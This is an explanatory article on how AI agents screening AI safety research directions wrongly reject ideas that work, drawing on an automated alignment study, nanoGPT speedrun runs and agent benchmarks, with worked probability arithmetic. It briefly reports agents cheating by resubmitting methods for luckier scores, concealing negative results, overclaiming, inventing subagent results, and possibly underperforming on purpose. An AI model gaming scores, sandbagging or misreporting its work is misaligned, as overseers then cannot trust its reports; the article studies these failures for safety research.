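# When an AI agent reports that a safety idea does not work: the expected cost of wrong rejections and how much re-checking they deserve

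## What it means for an AI agent to reject a research direction

AI safety research looks for ways to make AI systems honest, controllable and hard to misuse. A growing share of this work is done by AI agents, which are language models that can search the web, write code, run experiments and write up the results with little human involvement. Much of what these agents do is screening, which means briefly testing many safety techniques or lines of research ("directions") so that someone can decide which to pursue. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classes such experiments as empirical alignment research, separate from the conceptual work of deciding what to measure, which he considers trickier to automate. Screening rejects many directions, including some that would have worked.

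### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study that shows screening at scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to repair ten known failures of small open language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

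For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel. In each round, an agent read the survey and earlier scores, searched the web again, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up its first choice as a short paper without results. A monitoring model checked the code against the rules, which barred the agent from copying answers from a stronger model or training on benchmark data. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the outcome, and the score went onto a shared leaderboard with a snapshot of the code. The next round began in a fresh session, with a file recording the agent's earlier attempts and scores. Rounds continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising. The best method was tested further, and the others stayed on the leaderboard, where an agent could extend them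 or pass them over.

What counted as failure depended on the scoring rule. Each safety problem had three to five benchmarks, and for each one the evaluator computed the share of the possible improvement that training had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Each benchmark was scored as the fraction of the gap a method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies them together and takes the root, so a single benchmark at or below its baseline makes the overall score zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. A further check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, however good its safety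 score.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods for addressing ten failures, from 44 for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) to more than 200 for sycophancy. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (on sycophancy) and 96% (on reward hacking). On deception, the best method closed 82%, after more than 150 attempts. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

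As a human baseline, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented every idea faithfully and trained it three times with different random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison, and they are right, because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while each human idea was a single design that the researchers could not revise after submission. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, but we can't tell from the scores whether those ideas were bad or needed a second draft.

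In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues came close to testing revised versions of human ideas. They launched 30 new runs, each starting from one human idea, and told the agents to implement it faithfully and then improve it. These runs scored about the same as runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. But the instructions also let an agent switch to another mechanism after giving the human idea a fair try, so a good final score does not show that the original idea worked.

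The study was designed to measure how good the best method was. It does not estimate how many discarded methods would have worked, and a search that needs only one good method can succeed while missing many others.

### Nulls and errors in a programme of 200 directions

A null is an agent's report that it tested a direction and found no useful effect. In a side experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of agents proposed 1,188 methods but trained and scored only 453. The other 735 never ran, so they yielded no nulls. One low score is also not a null on a whole direction, because a direction can include many methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so most of the 200-odd attempts were variations on a single direction. A negative finding is also different from a decision to stop. *Into the Unknown*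 (2026), a benchmark of agents on open scientific problems, faults agents for abandoning a specified objective but not for negative findings as such.

A null is a false negative if the direction would have worked under a proper test. A false positive is a report of success on a direction that does not work. The Anthropic study contains a good candidate for a false positive. Chen and colleagues used Petri to test several deception methods with benchmark scores above zero. In Petri, one AI model stages conversations to provoke bad behaviour and grades the result from 1 (safe) to 10. The model produced by a method near the bottom of the ranking was graded 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5, so an agent that reported this method as a success because of its positive benchmark score would have been wrong.

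How many errors of each kind a screen makes also depends on the base rate and the screen's sensitivity. The base rate is the share of screened directions that would work under a proper test. Sensitivity is the share of those working directions that the screen reports as working.

Suppose a laboratory has its agents screen 200 directions. All the figures here are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Of the 200 directions, 20 would work, a base rate of 10%. The agents have a sensitivity of 60%, so they recognise 12 of the 20 and miss eight. They also report success on 10% of the 180 directions that do not work, which gives 18 false successes and 162 correct nulls.

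| Assumed figures | Agents report success | Agents report a null | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction would work | 12 true successes | 8 false negatives | 20 |
| Direction would not work | 18 false positives | 162 correct nulls | 180 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The laboratory sees only the bottom row, which shows 30 reported successes and 170 nulls. Of the successes, 18 are false, even though the false positive rate is only 10%, because that rate applies to the much larger group of directions that do not work. Only eight of the nulls are false, so a single null is far more trustworthy than a single reported success, but those eight make up 40% of the programme's working directions. The error rates here and below assume honest mistakes. Agents that deliberately underperformed would have a lower sensitivity and so produce more false negatives.

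Measuring sensitivity requires research directions whose true status is already known. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents research questions from published papers but withholds the original experiments and conclusions. Any published finding that an agent fails to recover counts as a false negative. False negatives can't be counted this way for a new safety technique, because there is no published answer to compare against.

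### Why a null is harder to check than a success

A successful test leaves a trained model and the program that produced it. Anyone with a GPU can rerun the program, try the model on fresh benchmarks or apply the method to a larger model, and Chen and colleagues did all three with their winners. A failed test also leaves a program, and in the Anthropic study it left a written description that the agent had finalized before seeing the result. But rerunning a failed program mostly confirms that the program fails. One working example is enough to show that an idea can work, but an agent that rejects a direction is claiming that no reasonable way of carrying it out works, usually after trying only one or a handful.

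A null result can therefore have several causes, and the score alone does not show which one applies. The idea may be wrong, or the code may be faulty. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect's account of 153 agent runs on speeding up the training of a small language model, describes one agent whose attempts at the same technique failed twice because of its own bugs.

The settings may also be wrong. In one of the Anthropic study's experiments on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, but let them build the examples freely, including from the target model's own outputs. The best method closed 4.5% of the gap, slightly less than the 6.0% reached by agents confined to unaltered public datasets. Those two results alone would suggest that freedom to construct data doesn't help. But when Chen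 and colleagues kept that freedom and allowed one extra training term, which pulls the model's output probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of itself, the best method closed 18.7%. Each condition was run only once, on a single failure, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the difference is large enough to suggest that self-made data can look useless under one training objective and help under another. The compute budget also affects results. Only two of the 1,601 methods used reinforcement learning as their main technique, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the limit of one GPU and 30 minutes. A null result under that limit would be very weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

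The remaining cause is noise. The safety benchmarks in the study averaged around 200 test examples, and on 200 independent questions a model that truly scores about 50% has a standard error of roughly 3.5 percentage points. Suppose a method truly raises scores on four such benchmarks by five points each. Even if the baselines are exact, each benchmark has about an 8% chance of coming out at or below its baseline, and there is about a 28% chance that at least one of the four will. The method then scores zero because the results are combined with a geometric mean. This would almost never happen to a method that raised every benchmark by 15 points, so noise of this size mainly hides modest effects.

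Pass-or-fail checks also add noise. In a week-long run on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger open model, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often than before. The winning method passed this check by only 0.001 on a ten-point scale, so a slightly less favorable set of test conversations would have led them to reject it.

Drug discovery has faced the same ambiguity for much longer. Its laboratories use robots to test tens of thousands of compounds against a biological target. *Determining the Degree of Promiscuity of Extensively Assayed Compounds* counted 119,256 compounds that were inactive in every primary and confirmatory test on record, some of them after about 700 tests or more. Even so, it cites work suggesting that such compounds may prove active in other kinds of test. If anything, an AI agent's rejection of a research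 direction is weaker evidence, because the direction has rarely been tried more than a few times.

### Why dropped directions stay dropped

Researchers usually re-check successes rather than failures. *poolHiTS* explains that drug screens usually test each compound once, because repeating the whole screen would cost too much, and then retest a selection of the hits to weed out false ones. *Identification of Small Molecule Inhibitors of Clostridium perfringens ε-Toxin Cytotoxicity* describes a typical case, in which researchers retested 915 hits three times each and confirmed 158 of them (17%), though a higher dose of toxin in the second round probably accounts for part of the drop. The second round could not find any missed compounds, because it included none that had failed the first time. A laboratory that followed the same routine with the 200 assumed directions would retest the 30 successes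 and none of the 170 nulls.

There are good reasons for the habit of checking successes more than null results. Someone intends to use a success, so an error in it will harm their work, whereas a null result requires no further action. Human attention is also the scarce input, since an agent in the Anthropic study cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

With agents, though, a null result can also steer later work. In one comparison, *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents that organise their own experiments, gave its agents a file of directions that had already failed. Such a file prevents much duplicated work, but it also passes on any false negative as settled knowledge. A shared leaderboard can narrow a search even without such a file. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks, the teams began with more variety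 than teams sharing one idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, nearly all the proposals came from one of eight families of techniques. This may not have been a mistake, and on two of the ten failures the agents did change families when another began to score better. But an approach that did badly in its first few attempts was unlikely to be tried again.

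The study's rule against resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score made it even harder to retest a rejected idea. Such resubmissions made up 26 of the 39 attempts that the monitors confirmed as cheating. The rule is sensible, since an agent that can keep resubmitting will eventually report a false success, but it also forbids the easiest check on an unlucky failure, which is to run the same method again.

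Agents sometimes leave null results out of their reports. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a diagnostic study of agents on 100 research tasks, found overclaiming with concealed negative results in 78.1% of the analyses it examined. Someone reviewing the rejected directions in such a project would not have a full list of them.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that in most fields, later work tends to expose mistakes in individual experiments. They doubt that alignment research can rely on this, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. In any field, later work is less likely to expose a wrong rejection than a false success. People tend to discover a false success when they try to build on it, but nobody builds on a direction that an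 agent has reported as useless. A human manager reading the agents' reports may not notice the wrong rejection either, since Bowkis and colleagues list choosing between research directions among the tasks that people supervise badly. Agents can revisit rejected ideas without being told to, as the stronger models in Prime Intellect's runs did after the training recipe had changed.

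## How AI agents come to reject ideas that work

An agent can go wrong at any point between writing the code for an idea and writing the conclusion. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from machine learning problems outside AI safety, where researchers read the agents' logs afterwards or already knew the right answer. It probably applies to safety experiments too, because they also involve code, a training run, test examples and a written conclusion.

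### Bugs and crashes mistaken for bad ideas

In August 2026, Prime Intellect described 153 runs that provide a detailed record of agents trying and dropping ideas. The runs covered 18 models, all working on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Validation loss measures prediction error on held-out text. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entrant claimed 2,600. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs, no internet access, and no information about better recipes except that one existed.

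To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times, on random seeds it couldn't change, and reach an average loss below 3.27859. The small margin under 3.28 meant that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect started most models at least three times, compared the runs after about 24 hours and continued the most promising one, in the longest case for more than eight days. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best validated result for every model, including these six:

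| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,120 | 24.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 7.2% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because two runs of the same model ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Almost every model came up with the same winning ideas, but they ran their experiments and interpreted the results differently, and Prime Intellect attributes the large differences in the table to this. Much of its account concerns ideas that the weaker models discarded.

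Weaker models often took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 failed twice at row normalization, which rescales each row of a weight update to a common size, because of bugs in its scaling code. The failures were therefore not evidence about whether row normalization works.

An agent can set an idea aside before properly testing it, as a run by DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. The agent wanted to compare several versions of an optimizer called PSGD in a small simulation before paying for GPU time. The first simulation had a target that was mathematically impossible for the matrices the agent had chosen. In a later version, the agent's normalization step erased the quantity it was trying to measure. Then a numerical routine failed on one candidate, and two more candidates never ran. The agent moved PSGD down its list, although the simulation had produced almost no evidence against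 it. Prime Intellect presents this as an example of good research taste because the agent avoided an expensive run on an uncertain idea, and that may have been a sensible use of the budget.

An idea can still fail after the agent finds and fixes a bug. Kimi K3 tried SOAP, an optimizer that periodically rotates the gradients into a new coordinate system, and got a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the existing optimizer, Muon. The agent suspected its own code, so it tested SOAP on a toy problem with a known solution. After 400 steps, SOAP had covered only about a fifth of the distance to that solution, while plain gradient descent had come within 1% of it. SOAP's updates were almost at right angles to the gradient. The agent traced this to a running average of squared gradients, which its code rotated along with everything else. When the agent rebuilt that average after each rotation,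 the loss in real training fell to 3.57, which was still higher than Muon's.

The bug had therefore caused about 82% of SOAP's shortfall. The repaired version still lost to Muon by 0.26, in a contest where thousandths matter, and the agent rejected it again. Other settings might have narrowed the gap further, but the agent's verdict after the better test was the same as the one it had based on broken code.

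The invented programme of 200 directions shows why this will be common. Suppose also that bugs of this kind ruin 10% of the tests. Of the 20 ruined tests, two would be of directions that work and 18 of directions that don't, and nearly all of those 18 would have given a null result anyway. All 20 would look alike in the agents' reports, so someone who checked them for bugs would find many but recover at most two working directions.

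### Too few runs

The same training recipe gives slightly different losses on different random seeds, which set chance elements such as the model's starting weights. Prime Intellect found that weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after a single seed. If the noise is roughly at the level the one-in-a-thousand rule implies, an idea that truly lowers the loss by 0.001 would look no better than the baseline in about 30% of comparisons with one run on each side. An agent that drops a family because of such a result also loses the variants it never tried.

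The weaker models also discarded small gains that didn't meet the threshold for a record on their own. That threshold works well for preventing false records, but it is too strict for deciding whether an idea deserves another look, because several small gains can add up to a record. The stronger models kept weak signals until they could check them. They ran borderline ideas on three seeds and used eight only when their own estimate of the noise suggested it was worthwhile.

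The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too large, which was part of the challenge. An agent that trusted it would have dismissed some real gains as luck. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, they also discovered that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss slightly, because GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent could compare two recipes on a shared seed and detect differences that an ordinary comparison would miss with the same amount of compute. Stronger models are probably better at many things, so it's unclear from the ranking how much of their lead came from handling noise well.

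### Weak test sets

More runs don't help if the test itself is poor. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found this problem in what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent and asked one of the paper's authors to grade the result like a conference submission. One question was about the personality traits of language models, and the other was about alarms for prediction models whose accuracy has dropped. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in Anthropic's study, and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for GPUs.

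Both agents handled all the engineering, but both papers failed. The personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The graders thought the agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those the graders had first considered. But the agents rejected these hypotheses using small or artificial datasets and too little data to detect an effect. They had also started with their most ambitious ideas, so hasty rejection pushed them towards their weakest ones. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the personality paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting with each one it discarded.

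His team asked whether someone can measure and control a language model's personality by changing its weights in separate, combinable ways. The agent trained models to be more formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical. It had planned to show that such training also changes behaviour it hadn't trained for, but it dropped the claim when an early test found no such effect. It then used its computing power to repeat the negative result on Qwen models from 3 to 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3.

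Those repeats all shared the weaknesses of the original test, so they make the null result look more solid than it is. Africa criticised the training texts as small and poorly justified, and thought they were largely to blame for the failure to produce reward hacking or emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training on harmful examples). Both are difficult to produce even in good conditions. The agent made a similar point in its own final review, writing that it is unsurprising if training a model on a harmless tone doesn't lead to harmful actions. Africa found it interesting that a model could adopt the style of a misaligned model without acting like one, but if the training texts were too weak to produce misalignment, they may also explain that result.

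The agent working on alarms had a related problem, because its datasets were real but nearly all the changes it tested for were artificial. The alternative detector it recommended scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a good score on artificial changes can drop that much on real ones, a bad score on artificial changes is also a poor guide to how a detector would do on real ones.

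Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. This agent did find and use a real dataset, but its tests were still too small. The Claude agents had left more than half of their model budget unspent, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days. It spent most of it trying different hypotheses and had little left when it began to test one at a larger scale.

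Two research questions are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. These limitations weaken the claim that agents can't yet do open-ended research more than the finding that the agents' null results rested on thin tests, because the AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections.

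### Settings that hide an effect

An agent can get a wrong null result from a good dataset if it chooses the wrong settings. An example comes from FIRE-Bench, a benchmark in which Wang and colleagues ask agents to rediscover published findings. One of its source papers tested whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for patients of certain racial groups, and found that the model's output varied with patients' demographic attributes. The original researchers removed all racial cues from clinical notes, added back a single racial label and compared the model's predictions. According to Wang and colleagues, the agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other racial cues. Two of the four agents tested scored zero in all three attempts.

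One agent's report on this task describes a more careful experiment, in which the agent did remove the racial cues. The agent made five versions of the notes for each of 100 patients, identical except for the racial label, and found no significant differences. It concluded that, in this setting, GPT-3.5 didn't predict higher costs or longer stays for any group. But the agent could read only 182 of the model's 500 answers, because the rest weren't in the requested format. It also noted that its instructions had probably encouraged GPT-3.5 to ignore demographics. About 80% of the comparisons between labels gave exactly the same prediction. The prompt may have suppressed the effect the agent was testing for, and with so many answers missing, the agent would have had difficulty detecting any effect that remained.

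A poor copy of a method can make the method look worse than it is, just as poor settings can. The alarm agent in the shadow evaluations reported that its recommended detector beat two established ones, but it had tested its own approximation of one of them, D3M, even though the original code was public. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, asked why the agent had done this and whether the copy performed as well as the original. Until someone compares the two, the result is weak evidence against D3M. The same applies whenever an agent rebuilds a published safety technique from its description and finds that it doesn't work.

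### Conclusions wider than the test

An agent can wrongly reject an idea by drawing too broad a conclusion from a correct result, as the alarm agent did. It was working on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. Given some rows with labels and some without, TabPFN predicts the missing labels without further training. Its accuracy can drop unnoticed when the unlabeled rows come from a different population. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect such a drop without the true labels, ignore harmless changes, and use something specific to models of this type.

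The agent ruled out all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Nguyen confirmed in his review, from his own experience, that the signals the agent tried don't work, so the individual negative results were probably right. But he called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no internal signal could help. The agent had raised the same objection in its own final review but left the claim in the paper.

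The agent concluded that nobody can detect a change in how labels depend on the inputs if the inputs themselves look the same. That is plausible, because without labels the new rows would give no sign of the change. The agent also concluded that when the inputs do change, the model's internals give no advantage over simpler methods. The four researchers who posed the question have since reported that they do give an advantage, in *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detector called CALD that uses the model's internals.

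1. Set aside a small "anchor" set of familiar rows with known labels.
2. Take a batch of new rows and record the model's own predictions for them.
3. Briefly retrain the last part of the model with two goals: to stay correct on the anchor set and to disagree with its own predictions on the new batch. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the two losses.
4. Measure the loss on the anchor set afterwards.

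If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, the model is confident about its predictions on them, and pushing it away from those predictions also disturbs its answers on the anchor set, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows are very different, the model is already unsure about them, and pushing it away from its predictions barely affects the anchor set, so the anchor loss falls. CALD first repeats the procedure on K batches of familiar data to establish which losses are normal, then raises an alarm when a new batch's loss falls in the lowest α share of those losses. If the settings are fixed in advance, the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or 6% when α is 5% and K is 99.

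Nguyen and colleagues report that, on 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful changes and offered the best trade-off on harmless ones. Their proof that the signal exists covers only extreme changes. Its condition didn't hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it, although the mechanism behind it appeared on nine. They also used data they knew had changed to choose some settings for their main results, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover those results. If the results hold up, the agent's broad null result was a false negative, even though every narrow null result that led to it may have been correct.

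The experiment probably encouraged the agent to overreach. It had to submit a paper, so without a working detector, a sweeping negative claim was one of the few results it could offer. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think a human researcher might have backtracked much earlier. The agent could have given the problem to a subagent, a fresh copy of itself that had not seen the failed attempts, but it rarely did. The paper went through ten rounds of AI review, each ending in a "weak reject". In both shadow evaluations, the agents responded to serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without reconsidering the approach.

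A repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the alarm agent's null result. The agent checked the statistics and found an error, so the null result stood. Checking was good practice in this case, but an agent that checks only the results that contradict a null result will correct its false positives and miss its false negatives.

### Ideas that help only in combination

Some ideas only work in combination with other changes. In the speedrun, Opus 5 returned to a setting called β2, which controls how long the size of past gradients influences an optimizer. Tuning it hadn't helped before, but it produced a new record once the rest of the recipe had changed. Ideas that work can also stop helping when the recipe changes. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new form of normalization had made them useless. Prime Intellect concludes that a negative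 result in this contest applies only to the recipe on which the agent tested the idea.

When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began to test pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but useful together. Prime Intellect credits one late re-test with saving 31 steps, though it isn't clear whether that re-test involved a pair. Those 31 steps are about 5% of the 564 that Fable 5 saved in total. The gain was modest but valuable, because by then the agent had stopped finding improvements in any other way.

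Common rules of good experimental practice can make these combinations harder to find. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule that agents running experiments unattended should change one variable at a time. This makes each result easy to interpret, but an agent that only follows this rule will reject two ideas that work only in combination. Testing every pair isn't realistic, since the 200 directions in the invented programme would form 19,900 pairs. Agents need a reason to test two ideas together, such as a way that one could remove an obstacle to the other.

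Safety techniques can depend on each other too. In Anthropic's study, training data that the target model had helped to write looked useless until Chen and colleagues allowed an extra training term alongside it. The earlier null result was an error only if the agent claimed that the data doesn't help at all, rather than that it didn't help under the current training method. The null result on β2 was probably also accurate when Opus 5 recorded it, and later went out of date. A laboratory can't notice when a result has gone out of date if it records only which ideas failed and not the recipe on which they failed.

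### How often agents reject working ideas

FIRE-Bench comes closest to putting a number on these errors. Its 30 core tasks come from studies of language model behaviour at three leading machine learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. Along with the research question, the agent receives the datasets and the measure of success. Each agent attempted every task three times. A language model then split the agent's conclusions and the published findings into individual claims and checked which ones matched. Recall is the share of published claims that the agent recovered:

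| Agent software and model | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 49.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.3% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 41.4% |
| OpenHands with o4-mini | 36.6% |

Most of these runs date from August 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The results also varied widely, with standard deviations between 19 and 29 percentage points.

These figures include findings that an agent missed without rejecting anything, so they don't measure the agents' sensitivity. One task comes from a study showing that language models make best use of information at the beginning or end of a long text and worst use of information in the middle. One agent correctly reported that performance fell after the beginning but overlooked the slight recovery at the end. Wang and colleagues count that as a false negative, as they do when an agent looks for racial bias and reports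 that there is none, but only the report on racial bias is a null in the sense used here. The agents missed between 51% and 63% of the published claims, so the share they explicitly denied is at most that and probably much lower.

Wang and colleagues also traced each missed claim to a stage of the research. An AI model read the full log and proposed a cause, which the researchers then reviewed. Their categories cover most of the causes described above, and the last column shows how each could produce a wrong null in a screening programme:

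| Stage | Errors in FIRE-Bench | How it could lead to a wrong null |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Different method from the original study; answering a different question | A missing control hides the effect |
| Implementation | Unsound code | The agent can't extract the answers, so every score is zero |
| Execution | Very few samples; endless loops; stopping before the experiment has run | There is too little data to detect the effect |
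| Analysis | Right experiment, wrong reading of the results | The agent overlooks a trend |
| System | Missing access, failed calls to other services, policy blocks, timeouts | The agent treats a failed run as a failed idea |

In FIRE-Bench, the most common errors were in planning and in drawing conclusions. In the speedrun, agents rejected working ideas mainly because of bugs, noise and changes in the recipe. The difference makes sense because the speedrun fixes the goal and the measurement in advance, while FIRE-Bench leaves the design of the experiment to the agent. Anthropic's screening of safety techniques is closer to the speedrun in this respect. Where agents design their own tests, as in the shadow evaluations, wrong rejections are more likely to come from the design.

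*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* suggests that agents oversell their ideas more than they give up on them too soon. It found overclaiming and concealed negative results in most of the analyses it examined. The study ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks drawn from published science in seven fields, which produced 800 complete records. Human experts sorted the failures they saw into 45 patterns, and an AI judge then applied the same scheme to all the records after reading the code, data and logs. On 50 records that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler judge given only the transcript reached 0.53, which suggests that many failures are hard to detect without the underlying files.

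Kirgis and colleagues saw the reverse. They found no sign in the logs that the agents had hidden experiments or misrepresented their data in the final papers. The agents started with claims that would have been easier to sell and abandoned them in favour of negative results. The experimental setup may partly explain this. The main agent was told to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five cases in which a subagent had invented or misreported a result. It also faced repeated rounds of harsh review. Such measures may reduce overselling while pushing an agent towards safe negative claims, though two research questions are too few to establish that.

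Neither pattern makes the null results that agents do report more reliable, and where agents conceal negative results, some of their reported successes are actually null results. Zimmer and colleagues warn from their own experience that agents can also hold on to a bad idea, particularly when the research plan lacks detail. Simply telling agents to be more persistent would therefore risk making this problem worse.

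No one appears to have published a false negative rate for agents that screen safety directions. Prime Intellect describes individual wrong rejections without counting them, and FIRE-Bench counts missed findings of every kind in a different field. The 60% sensitivity assumed for the invented programme is therefore not based on a measurement, and a real programme's sensitivity could be well above or below it.

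## Estimating the chance that a given null is wrong

Anyone deciding whether to trust a null needs to know the false omission rate, which is the share of similar nulls that are wrong. In the invented programme of 200 directions, eight of the 170 nulls are wrong, so the rate is 4.7%. A real laboratory doesn't know which of its nulls are wrong, so it has to estimate the rate from how many of its directions work and how good its tests are at finding them.

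### From the base rate to the false omission rate

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. An agent can arrive at a null in two ways. Either the direction works and the agent misses it, which has probability b(1 − s), or the direction doesn't work and the agent correctly says so, which has probability (1 − b)(1 − f). The false omission rate is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

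false omission rate = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The assumed figures are that 10% of directions work, that the test detects 60% of those, and that it wrongly passes 10% of the rest. The probability that a direction works but gets a null is then 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the probability that it doesn't work and gets a null is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The share of nulls that are wrong is therefore 0.04 / 0.85, or 4.7%, so a null only roughly halves the chance that a direction works, which was 10% before the test.

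The next table repeats the calculation for other assumed base rates and sensitivities, with the false positive rate fixed at 10%:

| Base rate | Sensitivity 30% | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 4.5% |

At a sensitivity of 60%, the same null has a 0.9% chance of being wrong in a field where almost no ideas work and a 16% chance in one where nearly a third do. So when a laboratory gets better at choosing which directions to screen, its base rate rises and its nulls become less trustworthy, even though its tests haven't changed.

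The false positive rate, f, has little effect on the programme's false omission rate, which would be 4.3% if f were zero and 5.3% if f were 20%. A laboratory that only wants to know how far to trust its nulls can therefore use a rough guess at f.

The 4.7% is an average over all 170 nulls, and the chance that an individual null is wrong can be much higher or lower. If the agent reported a null because its code crashed, the test's sensitivity was zero and the direction still has a 10% chance of working. To apply the formula to a single null, someone has to judge the base rate for that type of direction and the sensitivity of that test.

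### How noise limits what a test can find

An agent can miss a research direction that works, even with correct code and sensible settings, because results vary from run to run. A test's power is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. Power sets an upper limit on sensitivity, since bugs and poor settings can only add to the misses.

Suppose an agent trains a model n times with a new method and n times without it, then compares the two averages. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the agent reports success only if the new average is ahead by at least 1.645 of those standard deviations, which a useless method would manage 5% of the time. For a method with a true gain of d,

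power = Φ((d/σ)√(n/2) − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. With a true gain of one standard deviation and eight runs on each side, this is Φ(2 − 1.645), or 64%.

| Runs on each side | Power for a gain of 1σ | Gain detected 80% of the time | Power for a gain of 1σ on shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3.5σ | 41% |
| 3 | 34% | 2.0σ | 79% |
| 8 | 64% | 1.2σ | 99% |

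The last column assumes a correlation of 0.75 between the two sides. All figures assume normally distributed noise of known size. An agent that has to estimate the noise from the same few runs will have less power.

Suppose noise were the only cause of misses and the base rate were 10%. A null from one run on each side would then barely lower the chance that the direction works, from 10% to 8.8%. With three runs on each side, a null would lower it to 7.2%, and with eight, to 4.1%. To detect a gain of one standard deviation 80% of the time, the agent would need 13 runs on each side. For a gain half as large, it would need about four times as many, or 50.

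A laboratory that screens 200 directions against the same baseline can gain statistical power with less compute than adding runs to every test would take. It can run the baseline many times at the start and compare every direction with the average. The baseline then adds almost no noise, and three runs of a new method detect a gain of one standard deviation 53% of the time instead of 34%.

Running both versions on the same seeds can help even more. The two versions may then start from the same weights and see the training data in the same order. A lucky seed then tends to raise both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the luck. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores across seeds, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n). At a correlation of 0.75, this halves the noise, as would running four times as many seeds.

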